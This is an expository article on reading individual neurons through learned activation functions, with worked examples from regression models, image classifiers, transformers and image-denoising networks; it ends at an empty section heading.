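# Reading Single Neurons Through Their Learned Activation Functions

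## What a learned activation function is and how one is read

An artificial neural network is built from simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a function of one variable, called the activation function. In most networks, the designer picks one activation function for all the neurons. Training, the automatic adjustment of a network's numbers to fit data, then changes only the weights. In some networks, training also shapes the activation function, usually separately for each neuron, and the result is called a learned activation function.

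A learned activation function has one input and one output, so anyone can plot it as a curve. This appeals to people who want to know what a network does, because a trained network is otherwise a long table of numbers, while a curve that stays flat and then climbs can be described in a sentence. Statisticians had the idea early. In *Projection Pursuit Regression*, Friedman and Stuetzle (1980) fitted data with a sum of smooth curves, each applied to a different weighted sum of the inputs, and they recommended the method partly because its results were easy to draw.

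### The parts of a neuron

Write x for the list of inputs to a neuron and w for the list of its weights. The neuron works in two steps, which Apicella, Donnarumma and colleagues (2020), in *A survey on modern trainable activation functions*, keep carefully apart. It first computes

z = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b,

where b is a constant called the bias. The number z is the pre-activation. The neuron then applies its activation function s, and its output is s(z).

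Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a neuron with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and no bias. The products are 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606, and their sum, the pre-activation z, is 0.666. The activation function is the rectifier, or ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the output is also 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has the same inputs but weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its pre-activation is about −3.02, so its output is 0.

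The next unit multiplies this output, s(z), by an outgoing weight, v, and adds the product to its running total. That product, v·s(z), is the neuron's whole contribution to the unit. A neuron that feeds many units has an outgoing weight for each, so its contribution can be large and positive at one unit and negative at another.

### Why neurons with a fixed function are hard to read

The rectifier is the same function at every neuron, so plotting it gives no information about any particular one. Neurons differ only in their weights, and beyond the first layer those weights apply to the outputs of other neurons, which also need explaining.

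Researchers have mostly avoided this problem by asking which inputs make a neuron's output large. Feucht and Bau describe several versions of this approach. In 2009 Dumitru Erhan adjusted an arbitrary image step by step to make a chosen neuron's output as large as possible. Later researchers matched neurons in an image classifier to the objects that activated them. When they switched off a single neuron that responded to snow, accuracy on the class "ski resort" fell by 9 to 10 percent.

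A label like "snow" is reliable only if the neuron responds to one thing, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Someone who looks only at that neuron's ten strongest inputs might see ten cities and miss the other features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a neuron polysemantic only if its output is large for two distinct concepts and changing that output changes the network's behaviour on both.

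One common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows with a small example that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough dimensions for every feature. If two neurons each represent one feature, rotating the arrangement by 45° makes one neuron carry the sum of the features and the other their difference, up to a constant factor. Each neuron then responds to both features, so neither feature can be read from a single neuron, but rotating back recovers both exactly.

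Neurons with fixed activation functions can still be informative. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject ("The parents are", "The parent is"). When they held all but about 200 neurons at their average outputs, the model preferred the correct verb form almost as strongly as before. On a task that required going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, they found small groups of neurons that handled single steps. This is good evidence that a few neurons can account for a behaviour, but weaker evidence about what a single neuron does, since a neuron can matter a great deal to verb agreement and still respond to other things in other sentences.

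### Letting training shape the function

To make s learnable, a designer writes it as a formula with adjustable numbers in it, and training adjusts those numbers along with the weights. *Learning Activation Functions to Improve Deep Neural Networks* (2014) uses a piecewise linear form, meaning a chain of straight segments joined at hinges:

s(z) = max(0, z) + a₁·max(0, −z + t₁) + … + a_S·max(0, −z + t_S).

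The designer chooses S, the number of extra hinges. Training sets the a's, which control the slopes, and the t's, which place the hinges. *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024) points out that training sets them independently for each neuron. With a single hinge at zero, the function is the ordinary rectifier when a₁ = 0, the absolute value of z when a₁ = 1, and a function with a slope of 0.1 on the negative side when a₁ = −0.1. The hinges add 2S numbers per neuron, so five hinges in each of 1,000 neurons add 10,000 numbers.

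Four other forms are common:

- A spline is a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces joined at points called knots. Training sets the heights of a row of overlapping bumps that add up to the curve.
- A cosine sum adds cosine waves of different frequencies, and training sets how much of each wave goes in.
- A rational function divides one polynomial by another, with learned coefficients in both.
- Interpolation between control points starts from fixed positions along the z axis. Training sets the height of the curve at each position, and a fixed rule fills in the gaps.

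Some features of the curve come from the form of its formula. A sum of cosines with evenly spaced frequencies eventually repeats, a rational function can rise sharply where its denominator gets small, and the piecewise linear form above is always straight far from zero. A reader who sees one of these features should suspect the formula before attributing the feature to the data.

Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models*, instead gave each learned function its own small network, with one input, one output, and typically two hidden layers of 25 and 10 units. Apicella and colleagues show that many learned activation functions are equivalent to small subnetworks of ordinary fixed-function neurons. For instance, the piecewise linear form is equivalent to S + 1 rectifiers that share the input z. In such cases, a deeper ordinary network,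 suitably constrained, could do anything that a network with learned functions can. The advantage of learned functions is that they are easier to read, because a single plot shows everything that a subnetwork with one input and one output computes.

In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), as Barez and colleagues describe it, each connection between units has its own learned function, called an edge function, and the units only add up what they receive. A neuron with two inputs adds the weighted inputs and a bias before applying its function, computing s(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), while a KAN unit adds the inputs after the edge functions have been applied, computing ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂). The horizontal axis of an edge function is therefore a single upstream quantity, which may already have a name, whereas the horizontal axis of a neuron's curve is a mixture of inputs. But a KAN has many more curves to look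 at, one for every connection.

### What a reading needs

The horizontal axis of a neuron's curve is the mixture z, so the curve means little without the incoming weights. The weights, bias and curve together determine the neuron's response to every possible input, because the output depends on the input only through z. If a direction d is perpendicular to w, moving the input from x to x + d changes z by w·d = 0, so the output stays the same whatever the shape of s. For example, with weights (1, 1) and no bias, the inputs (3, 2), (4, 1) and (10, −5) all give z = 5 and therefore the same output.

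If a neuron has two inputs, one can draw its output over the whole input plane. This drawing, called the response map, consists of parallel stripes, and a cut straight across them gives back the curve. With n inputs, the output stays constant along n − 1 independent directions. Mathematicians call such a function a ridge function, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Ridge function* lists neurons among its examples. Learning s changes the profile across the stripes but cannot bend them. A neuron in a deeper layer has the same structure over the previous layer's outputs, but its stripes are usually curved when drawn over the network's original inputs.

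The next thing to check is the visited range, the interval of z values that the data produce. Suppose a neuron has learned s(z) = z², and a plot from −5 to 5 shows a U. If the data only give z between 4 and 5, the line 9z − 20 matches the curve at both ends and is off by at most 0.25 in between. The neuron is therefore nearly linear on this data, and an interpretation based on the U would describe inputs that never occur. No data point corrects the curve outside the visited range, so its shape there is a by-product of the formula and its starting values. In *Enhancing Explainability of Neural Networks through Architecture Constraints*, Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2019) account for the visited range in the model itself. They shift and scale every curve so that its average is 0 and its average square is 1 over the values the data produce, and they penalise wiggles at those same values.

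The height of a curve s has no meaning without the outgoing weight v, which that scaling also deals with. Doubling s and halving v leaves the contribution v·s(z) unchanged. So does flipping the sign of both, although the curve then falls where it used to rise. The piecewise linear form is an extreme case, because its slope is exactly 1 to the right of zero and of all its hinges, and only the weight and bias that follow can adjust the size and offset. Vaughan and colleagues handle this by plotting the product v·s(z) beside a chart of the incoming weights. Yang and colleagues instead fix the size of the curves, and can then rank neurons by the size of v as a share of the total.

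Friedman and Stuetzle give an example of a successful reading. They used 213 air-quality records from San Jose to predict the amount of suspended particles from wind speed, temperature, sunshine and wind direction. The most useful weighted sum was roughly temperature minus wind speed, both in standardised units. Its curve was flat for low values and then rose in a nearly straight line. So in the fitted model, warm, still conditions go with more particles, and below a certain value of the sum, temperature and wind speed hardly matter. This reading takes the meaning of the axis from the weights and the threshold from the curve. It doesn't establish that the air over San Jose really works this way. Vaughan and colleagues distinguish explaining what a model computes from recovering the process that produced the data, and they concede that a user will never know how close a given model comes to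 recovering that process.

### Two squares that multiply

It is possible to have all of these parts, read every neuron correctly, and still miss what the network does. The simplest case rests on an identity from school algebra:

x₁·x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²) / 4.

Two neurons are enough to compute the right-hand side. The sum neuron has incoming weights (1, 1), and the difference neuron has incoming weights (1, −1). Neither has a bias, and each has learned the square, s(z) = z². The outgoing weights are 1/4 for the sum neuron and −1/4 for the difference neuron, and the output unit adds the two contributions. At the input (3, 2), the pre-activations are 5 and 1, the squares are 25 and 1, and the output is (25 − 1)/4 = 6.

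| Input (x₁, x₂) | x₁ + x₂ | Sum neuron contributes | x₁ − x₂ | Difference neuron contributes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 5 | 6.25 | 1 | −0.25 | 6 |
| (4, 1) | 5 | 6.25 | 3 | −2.25 | 4 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 6.25 | 5 | −6.25 | 0 |
| (4, 3) | 7 | 12.25 | 1 | −0.25 | 12 |
| (−3, 2) | −1 | 0.25 | −5 | −6.25 | −6 |

The sum neuron contributes a quarter of the square of x₁ + x₂. This reading is exact and complete, as is the reading of the difference neuron. But neither neuron's curve shows the product of x₁ and x₂. In the first three rows, the sum neuron contributes 6.25 each time while the product falls from 6 to 0. The product appears only when the output unit adds the two neurons' contributions.

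Switching neurons off one at a time might not reveal it either. Without the difference neuron, the network outputs 6.25 at (3, 2), close enough to the correct answer of 6 that a careless tester might call the neuron unimportant. At (5, 0), the network would also output 6.25, but the correct answer is 0.

The two neurons are also, up to scale, the 45° rotation from Shi and colleagues' example. If x₁ and x₂ stood for unrelated features, each neuron would respond to both, yet its curve would still be a clean parabola. A clean curve is therefore not evidence that a neuron has a single meaning, because the curve describes what the neuron does with its inputs after they have been mixed.

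Fitting procedures find this solution without having it built in. Friedman and Stuetzle generated 200 noisy data points from the product of two inputs between −1 and 1. Their method adds one weighted sum at a time, each time choosing the one that explains the most remaining variation. It first chose weights of 0.71 and 0.70, which is very nearly a plain sum, and then chose very nearly a plain difference. The curve fitted to each was a pure quadratic. The procedure then stopped because the best third candidate explained less than a tenth of the remaining variation. Friedman and Stuetzle recognised the product by considering both curves and both sets of weights together.

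Vaughan and colleagues set a harder test in which the product was one of several terms. Their data followed 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂² + 0.5x₃x₄ + 0.3x₅² plus noise, with a sixth input that had no effect. The network used five of its 20 available learned functions and reached a mean squared error of 0.0028, against a floor of 0.0025 set by the noise. One of the five was a straight line for x₁, and the other four were parabolas. Two of the parabolas represented the squared terms in x₂ and x₅, while the other two jointly produced the product x₃x₄. Since all four are parabolas, the reader has to tell the two pairs apart by their incoming weights, which fall on both x₃ and x₄ for each parabola in the product pair. Even then, the reader has to know the identity and think of trying it. The pair also may not be a plain sum and difference, since squares of other mixtures of x₃ and x₄ can give exactly the same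 product.

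## Image classifiers in which every neuron learns its own function

Image classifiers have thousands of neurons and take pixels as input, whereas the networks that recovered a product had at most 20 learned functions and named inputs. *Learning Activation Functions to Improve Deep Neural Networks*, by Forest Agostinelli, Matthew Hoffman, Peter Sadowski and Pierre Baldi, describes early image classifiers in which each neuron learns its own function. In much of the later work, all the neurons in a layer, or even in the whole network, share one function, so plotting it doesn't show how one neuron differs from another.

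### A separate curve for each neuron

Agostinelli and colleagues call their neurons adaptive piecewise linear units. Each applies the hinge formula from the previous section, s(z) = max(0, z) + Σ aᵢ·max(0, −z + tᵢ), with S hinges in the sum. With one hinge, where a = 0.5 and t = 1, the curve is a lopsided V with slope −0.5 below z = 0, slope 0.5 between 0 and 1, and slope 1 above 1.

A network with M such neurons has 2SM extra learned numbers. M can be large, because a convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image, and each position counts as a neuron. Agostinelli and colleagues point out that their formula adds few enough numbers for every position to have its own function. Two neurons with identical weights could then have different curves. With 96 filters at 32 × 32 positions, there would be 98,304 functions, and five hinges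 in each would add 983,040 numbers.

They tested the units on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes. The plain network had three convolutional layers followed by two ordinary layers of 2,048 neurons. A second design, network-in-network, adds small networks after the filters. The table gives average test errors over five runs. The leaky rectifier in the middle column has a small fixed slope below zero, shared by all neurons. They tried several slopes and chose the best.

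| Network and data | Rectifier | Leaky rectifier | Learned functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, CIFAR-10 | 12.56% | 11.86% | 11.38% |
| Plain, CIFAR-100 | 37.34% | 35.82% | 34.54% |
| Network-in-network, CIFAR-10 | 9.67% | 9.75% | 9.59% |
| Network-in-network, CIFAR-100 | 35.96% | 36.00% | 34.40% |

Shifting and mirroring the training images lowered the best errors to 7.51% and 30.83%, the lowest that Agostinelli and colleagues knew of at the time. In the plain networks, one well-chosen slope shared by every neuron gave more than half of the improvement. The 0.08-point difference in the third row is smaller than the variation between runs. On a physics task, separating collisions that produce a Higgs boson from similar-looking background, the score also rose only slightly, from 0.803 to 0.804, where 1 is perfect.

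A control experiment gives better evidence that the learned shapes matter. With one hinge per neuron, frozen at its random starting position, the CIFAR-10 error was 12.55%, almost exactly the rectifier's. When training could move the hinge, the error fell to 11.59%. Using ten hinges per neuron gave about the same error, 11.60%. *Polynomial, trigonometric, and tropical activations* (2025) reports that learning the functions' coefficients also consistently improved performance in a larger image classifier with 28 million parameters.

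Agostinelli and colleagues then plotted the activation functions of sample neurons before and after training, and overlaid up to 1,000 curves from each layer. Some looked like leaky rectifiers. The curves varied more for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, and most for the Higgs data, though there they varied less in the higher layers. The researchers concluded that networks learn a diverse set of functions, so using the same function for every neuron may be suboptimal.

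That conclusion is about the whole population of neurons. The paper doesn't match any curve to the images that drive its neuron, and it makes no claim about what any neuron detects. Every curve started from a random shape, so some of the variety was there before training. Large hinge values also had to be penalised, because training could otherwise pair very steep curves with very small weights. The heights in the plots therefore depend partly on the penalty.

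### One function for the whole network

In *Learning Neural Activations*, Minhas and Asif (2019) wanted to see what shapes activation functions would take if they were trained only to reduce error. Like Vaughan and colleagues, they used a small network as the learned function, but all the neurons in the main network shared it. A small network with N hidden units adds only 3N + 1 parameters.

Minhas and Asif's first test used two classes of points, one clustered around (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other around (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The shared function was roughly symmetric about zero, which suits this task. A neuron with weights (1, 1) computes 2 and −2 at the centres of the first class and 0 at both centres of the second, so a curve with the same output at 2 and −2 but a different output at 0 separates the classes. They got a similar shape when they built the small network from S-shaped sigmoid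 functions instead of rectifiers, so the formula probably isn't responsible for it.

The curves were harder to explain on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A single function shared by the whole network resembled a leaky rectifier. When each layer had its own function, the first layer learned a V-shaped curve, the second an inverted leaky rectifier, and the later fully connected layer something close to a straight line. Despite these differences, accuracy was 99.2% in every case, the same as with ordinary rectifiers. The inversion in the second layer may not be a real difference, since changing the sign of the outgoing weights could cancel it.

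Yoon, Orhan and colleagues (2021), in *Two-argument activation functions learn soft XOR operations like cortical neurons*, gave each neuron two weighted sums, z₁ and z₂, and a learned function of both. Again, the whole network shared one function. They trained it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and plotted its output only over the region containing 99% of the values it received, so the plot leaves out inputs the function rarely or never received.

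The learned surfaces looked like quadratic functions, so Yoon and colleagues fitted

f(z₁, z₂) = c₁z₁² + c₂z₂² + c₃z₁z₂ + c₄z₁ + c₅z₂ + c₆

and computed c₁c₂ − c₃²/4. A negative value means that the surface is a saddle, rising in one direction and falling in another. The simplest saddle is the product z₁z₂, which is positive when its two arguments have the same sign and negative when they differ. Yoon and colleagues read this as a soft version of XOR, the logical operation that asks whether exactly one of two statements is true. They also compared it to a 2020 finding that part of a single human brain cell can compute XOR.

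The sign of c₁c₂ − c₃²/4 is useful because it stays the same if the two sums are rotated or mixed in any other reversible linear way. It would be the same for z₁z₂ as for the difference of squares that took two neurons in the previous section. The saddle appeared in 78% of 48 trials with convolutional networks, while networks without convolutions leaned towards bowls or domes, though not by a statistically significant margin. Yoon and colleagues also suggest a more modest explanation, that training favours smooth functions and a quadratic is the simplest nonlinear one. Since every neuron has the same saddle, the XOR reading describes an operation available throughout the network, and the weights determine what each neuron applies it to.

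### The same task can produce different curves

In these experiments, training adjusted the function and the weights together. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) separated them in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* to find out which functions help a new network learn a given task. An inner loop trains a network from fresh random weights with the function held fixed. An outer loop then adjusts the function to reduce the error on held-out data. The function is made of straight segments connecting about 50 control points. By default the whole network shares it, though Teney and colleagues also tried one per layer. Because the weights start again each time, the resulting curve describes a task and a type of network rather than a particular neuron.

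On image classification, the learned function depended on where the search began. Starting from a rectifier, the search arrived at a smooth curve very similar to GELU, a rounded rectifier already in wide use. Starting from a flat line at zero, it arrived at a wavelet, a short ripple that looks nothing like a rectifier. Both worked about as well as the rectifier itself, and the wavelet's performance shows that classifying images doesn't require a rectifier-like function.

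Teney and colleagues then trained networks on the same images to output the class as a single number, so that a picture of a 7 should produce 7. The learned curves became jagged, and accuracy improved. In one test, on pictures of clothing, it rose from 53.1% to 57.2%. They attribute this to the simplicity bias, the tendency of networks with rectifiers to fit data with simple functions, which hurts accuracy when the output has to change sharply between similar images. The supplement to *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* gives some reason to trust the jagged shapes, since the learned curves were nearly identical whether they were built from straight segments or smooth cubic pieces. It also shows that a curve isn't closely tied to its dataset. On CIFAR-10, the function learned on clothing reached 23.7%, compared with 22.6% for the function learned on CIFAR-10 itself.

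Another experiment bears more directly on what neurons represent. Teney and colleagues joined a handwritten digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph into one image, with both halves predicting the correct label during training. A network with rectifiers relied on the digit and ignored the photograph. The researchers learned one activation function that steered training towards the digit and another that steered it towards the photograph, although with long enough training the network still came to rely mainly on the simpler features. The shape of a function can therefore influence which features a network learns, but they needed test images in which only one half was informative to show this, because the curves alone wouldn't have revealed it. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) extends this work to transformers, the design behind most language models, and to tasks such as code and algorithmic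 reasoning.

### One function per layer

Several recent designs give each layer its own function. The simplest comes from Bachmann (2026), in *dynActivation*, where each layer learns two numbers, α and β:

f(z) = (α − β)·g(z) + β·z.

Here g is a standard function such as Mish, another rounded rectifier. The slope of f approaches α for large positive z and β for large negative z, so f is nearly a straight line when α and β are about equal. In a 50-layer network trained on MNIST, α stayed above 1 and β slightly below 0 in the early fully connected layers, so their functions remained close to Mish. In layers 30 to 45, α ended up between 0.45 and 0.50 and β between 0.51 and 0.55.

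Bachmann concludes that the activation functions in the deeper layers bend little and that the network behaves like one with about 20 layers. Weighted sums with only straight lines between them are equivalent to a single weighted sum. Unlike most of the other interpretations, this one doesn't depend on knowing what z represents, because a straight line has the same effect either way. The accuracy results also fit this interpretation. Bachmann's networks stayed above 95% at every depth from 1 to 75 layers, while networks with rectifiers fell below 80% at around 25. Still, small bends can add up over 16 layers. A direct test would replace those layers' functions with exact straight lines and measure the accuracy again.

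In other designs, a layer selects its function from a fixed set. *Flex-Act* (Kumar, Ritscher and colleagues, 2026) offers five standard functions, and the layer gradually settles on one during training. The tests used a single layer and artificial data generated by one of the five functions, so the correct choice was known. Without a correction, training favoured rectifiers whatever the data, because functions with large outputs receive larger updates. Someone inspecting the layer's choice would then have learned about the size of the outputs and little about the task. When Kumar and colleagues corrected for this, the error on data from a sigmoid fell from 0.0059 to 0.0011. *C²-INR* (2026) makes a similar selection for each filter, in networks that store an image instead of classifying it.

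A plot of a learned function can also show mostly its starting shape. *Learnable Spectral Activations* (2026) builds each layer's function from waves, again in networks that reproduce a single image. The functions start near a straight line and stay near it, with small ripples that vary from image to image.

In *Transformers with Learnable Activation Functions*, Fang, Lee and colleagues (2022) saw much larger changes in a 12-layer language model. Each layer had a learned rational function that started as a close copy of GELU. After training on Wikipedia, the curves differed between layers and none resembled GELU. Further training on specific tasks changed the top layer's curve most, which agrees with earlier evidence about the top layers of such models.

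Fang and colleagues suggest that the curves could help people understand language models, but two of their results make this less convincing. Freezing the functions during task-specific training lowered the average score on a set of language tasks only from 79.40 to 79.28, so the task-specific shapes contributed very little. On two tasks that compare pairs of sentences, the top layer's function gave outputs close to zero. They proposed that this part of the layer could be removed, but left the test to future work. The test is necessary because large weights on these outputs can make up for their small size.

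There is also a theoretical reason to use rational functions. In *Rational Neural Networks have Expressivity Advantages*, Tang and Townsend (2026) prove that networks with learned rational functions can approximate networks with standard fixed functions at very little extra size, while the reverse can take far more parameters. Their result leaves open how to interpret the learned functions.

### What the horizontal axis stands for

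Suppose a neuron in the plain CIFAR-10 network of Agostinelli and colleagues has learned a symmetric V. In the first layer, the neuron combines 5 × 5 pixels in three colours, so its 75 weights can be drawn as a small coloured patch. If the patch shows an edge, light on the left and dark on the right, the V means that the neuron responds to the edge whichever side is light, and the patch and the curve together give a complete reading of the neuron. A neuron in the third layer combines 5 × 5 positions from 128 filters, so it has 3,200 weights, and its inputs have already passed through other learned curves. The same V still means that the neuron responds strongly when z is strongly negative or strongly positive, but neither the curve nor a drawing of the weights shows which image patterns produce those values.

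*Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) also contrasts models whose learned functions belong to named inputs with convolutional networks, whose features need indirect interpretation. One indirect method is activation maximisation, the kind of image search that Erhan ran in 2009. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) describes how adding a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels keeps the image smooth. If a neuron's learned function is V-shaped, the search may climb one arm and miss the other. A researcher who has seen the curve knows to search for large positive and large negative z separately.

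Extreme images aren't enough either. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a method that labels neurons in image networks automatically, produced descriptions that fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but images in the top 1% and 5% began to show quite different concepts. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) proposes giving each concept its own range of a neuron's output, centred on the average output for that concept. With a symmetric V, z = 3 and z = −3 give the same output, so the ranges would have to be ranges of z to keep the two arms separate. Marking typical images along the horizontal axis of a neuron's curve would show both what the neuron receives and what it does with it. Agostinelli and colleagues plotted their curves without such markings, so two neurons with the same curve may have nothing else in common.

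## Image restoration: functions that show what each filter removes or sharpens

Image restoration means recovering a clean image from a noisy, blurred or incomplete one. Some networks for this task are much easier to read than image classifiers. Each learned function receives the output of a filter applied to the image, and its output goes directly back to the pixels the filter covered. So the filter determines what the horizontal axis of the function's graph measures, and the function's effect on the image is visible without interpreting any further layers.

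The design grew out of diffusion, the process by which heat spreads and evens out temperature. Diffusing an image's brightness smooths out noise but also blurs edges. Pietro Perona and Jitendra Malik slowed diffusion wherever brightness changes sharply, using a function they chose by hand. Chen and Pock (2015), in *Trainable Nonlinear Reaction Diffusion*, learned such functions, along with the filters, from pairs of noisy and clean photographs.

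### One step of the network

The network repeats a short procedure a few times, and each repetition is a stage. If f is the noisy image and u is the current version of it, one stage computes

new u = u − Σ k̄ᵢ ∗ φᵢ(kᵢ ∗ u) − λ(u − f),

where ∗ means applying a filter at every position. Step by step:

1. Apply each filter kᵢ across the image. The result at each position is a weighted sum of nearby pixels, so it is a pre-activation z. Here it is also known as the filter's response.
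2. Pass each response through that filter's learned function φᵢ, which is the same at every position.
3. Filter back with k̄ᵢ, which is kᵢ rotated by 180°. This returns each value to the pixels it came from, in proportion to their original weights.
4. Subtract the total from the image. The last term, with a learned strength λ, also pulls the image back towards the noisy original.

The weights in each filter add up to zero, so a uniform patch gives a response of 0, while an edge or a speck of noise gives a positive or negative response. Chen and Pock also give every filter the same overall size. Interpreting a curve's height and sign requires the outgoing weights, which here are the filter itself. So whenever φ(z) has the same sign as z, the step pushes the response towards zero.

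### From the curve to a penalty

Suppose two neighbouring pixels have brightness a and b, so the filter (−1, 1) gives the response z = b − a. If we ignore the term that keeps the result close to the noisy image, one step adds φ(z) to a and subtracts it from b, which makes the new response z − 2φ(z). The table applies three invented functions to a small difference in brightness (4) and a large one (60).

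| Shape of φ for positive z | φ(4) | 100 and 104 become | φ(60) | 100 and 160 become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises, then levels off | 1 | 101 and 103 | 2 | 102 and 158 |
| Rises, then returns to zero | 1 | 101 and 103 | 0 | 100 and 160 |
| Rises, then turns negative | 1 | 101 and 103 | −5 | 95 and 165 |

All three functions halve the small difference, which is probably noise. The large difference is more likely to be an edge. The first function weakens it slightly, the second leaves it unchanged, and the third sharpens it.

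The same information can be drawn as a penalty function ρ whose slope at each point is φ, so that ρ′ = φ. The area under the plot of φ, added up from zero outwards, gives ρ. The total penalty R is the sum of ρ(z) over all filters and positions. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) shows that the gradient of R with respect to the pixels comes from filtering the image, applying φ, and filtering back. Subtracting that result therefore moves the image in the direction that lowers the total penalty fastest.

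If φ never decreases, the slope of ρ never decreases either, so ρ is convex. In the table, the first function's penalty keeps rising as the response grows, the second's levels off, and the third's peaks and then falls, so past the peak a larger response gets a smaller penalty.

This depends on the matching filters before and after φ. In an ordinary network, the next layer has its own weights, and there is usually no penalty for the layer's output to reduce. The size of the step matters too. If φ(4) were 5, the pixels 100 and 104 would become 105 and 99, so the difference would reverse instead of shrinking. Chen and Pock let training set the scale of φ freely, so the sign of the curve doesn't rule this out.

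### Four shapes among 120 functions

One of Chen and Pock's networks has five stages with 24 filters each, and therefore 120 learned functions. They integrated all of them and found that most of the penalties resembled one of four shapes:

- A bowl, cut off at the sides, with its lowest values around zero. It smooths.
- An upside-down Mexican hat, with a minimum at zero and a peak on either side. Responses short of the peaks shrink, and responses beyond them grow. This is the third function in the table.
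- A hill that is lower at both ends. It makes responses grow, which sharpens edges.
- A double well, with a peak at zero and a minimum on either side. It moves responses towards two particular values, and so helps to form a certain structure in the image.

The function behind the Mexican hat closely resembles one that earlier researchers designed by hand to smooth and sharpen in the same process, and the double well matches penalties already used to generate textures.

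The shapes probably came from training. Every function started as φ(z) = 2z/(1 + z²), whose penalty has a single minimum at zero, so the extra peaks and wells can't be left over from the starting function. Chen and Pock also took the filters and functions from one stage, removed the pull towards the noisy image, and ran the stage repeatedly on random noise, which produced edge-like structures and repeating patterns. Pure smoothing would have flattened the noise, so some of the functions must amplify. Because the experiment runs a whole stage at once, it can't confirm the interpretation of any single curve.

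They also measured how much the learned functions help, using ten steps, 24 filters, and noise with a standard deviation of 25 on a 0–255 brightness scale. The scores are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels (dB), where higher is better.

| | Fixed function | Learned functions |
|---|---|---|
| Same filters and functions at every step | 28.47 | 28.60 |
| New filters and functions at every step | 28.56 | 28.86 |

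The 0.30 dB difference in the bottom row corresponds to roughly 7% less squared error. With larger filters and five stages, the network reached 28.92 dB. BM3D, the standard hand-designed method, scored 28.56 dB, and WNNM, the best method reported until then, scored 28.83 dB. On a single processor thread, WNNM took almost nine minutes to process a 512 × 512 image, while the network took less than four seconds. The shorter conference version, *On learning optimized reaction diffusion processes for effective image restoration* (2015), suggests that learned functions could bring similar gains in convolutional networks generally, an idea Agostinelli and colleagues had just tried in classifiers.

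The arrangement with the best score in the table, which gives each stage its own functions, is also the hardest to interpret. The penalty changes from one stage to the next, so the whole process doesn't reduce any single quantity. A curve from stage 3 still shows what that stage does to its input, but two other stages have already altered that input, and training adjusted all the stages together to improve the final image. A sharpening curve might be there mainly to undo blur from an earlier stage. Using the same functions at every stage avoids this problem but lowers the score by 0.26 dB.

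### Functions that can only rise

Goujon, Neumayer and colleagues (2022), in *A Neural-Network-Based Convex Regularizer for Inverse Problems*, accepted that kind of cost in exchange for guarantees. They define the restored image as the x that minimises

½‖x − y‖² + λR(x),

where y is the noisy image, the first term measures the distance from it, and R is the total penalty. They also require every φ to be non-decreasing. R is then convex, and gradient descent reaches the one best image from any starting point. Their main interest is medical imaging, where a result that depends on the starting point would be hard to trust.

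Each φ is a chain of straight segments with 21 knots, and training sets its height at each knot. To keep the curve from falling, the procedure takes the differences between neighbouring heights, replaces negative ones with zero, and adds them back up. For example, heights of 0, 2, 1 and 4 have differences of 2, −1 and 3. These become 2, 0 and 3, so the new heights are 0, 2, 2 and 5. A final shift makes the curve pass through zero in the middle.

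In most networks, a group of rectifiers can imitate a learned curve because one rectifier can cancel another through a negative outgoing weight. Matching filters on both sides prevent this cancellation, and Goujon and colleagues prove that rectifiers then can't closely imitate a learned curve that rises and levels off. In their denoising test, replacing the learned functions with rectifiers lowered the score from 28.12 to 26.75 dB.

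### Penalising bends

A curve with 21 knots can contain a lot of meaningless detail. Goujon and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training error, proportional to the total change in slope over all the knots. A curve whose successive slopes are 0, 1, 1 and 0 has a total change of 2. A curve with slopes 0, 1, 0.6, 1 and 0 has a total of 2.8, so training keeps the extra wiggle only if it reduces the denoising error by more than the penalty on the additional 0.8.

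The penalty is proportional to the size of each bend, so shrinking a small bend reduces it at the same rate as shrinking a large one. Small bends can therefore disappear completely, leaving the function straight at those knots. A penalty on squared bends would tend to leave many tiny ones. According to *The Role of Neural Network Activation Functions* (2019), earlier theoretical work had shown that functions made of straight segments are optimal under this kind of penalty, called second-order total variation. Some Kolmogorov-Arnold networks use related penalties on curvature.

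Most of the learned functions have three straight pieces, a rising one through zero and a flat one on either side. Goujon and colleagues report that the curves became simple during training even without the cost on bends, and that the cost made them simpler without hurting performance. Since φ gives the amount to subtract, its output is an estimate of the noise. If the curve levels off at 1, a response of 0.4 is removed entirely as noise, while a response of 5 loses 1 and keeps 4. Engineers have long denoised images this way using wavelets, which are fixed families of filters, and call the method soft thresholding. The match is only approximate because the learned filters overlap in what they measure.

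In one network, 8 of the 32 functions were zero everywhere, so their filters contributed nothing. Goujon and colleagues delete such filters, along with those whose functions are almost zero.

### Letting the curve come back down

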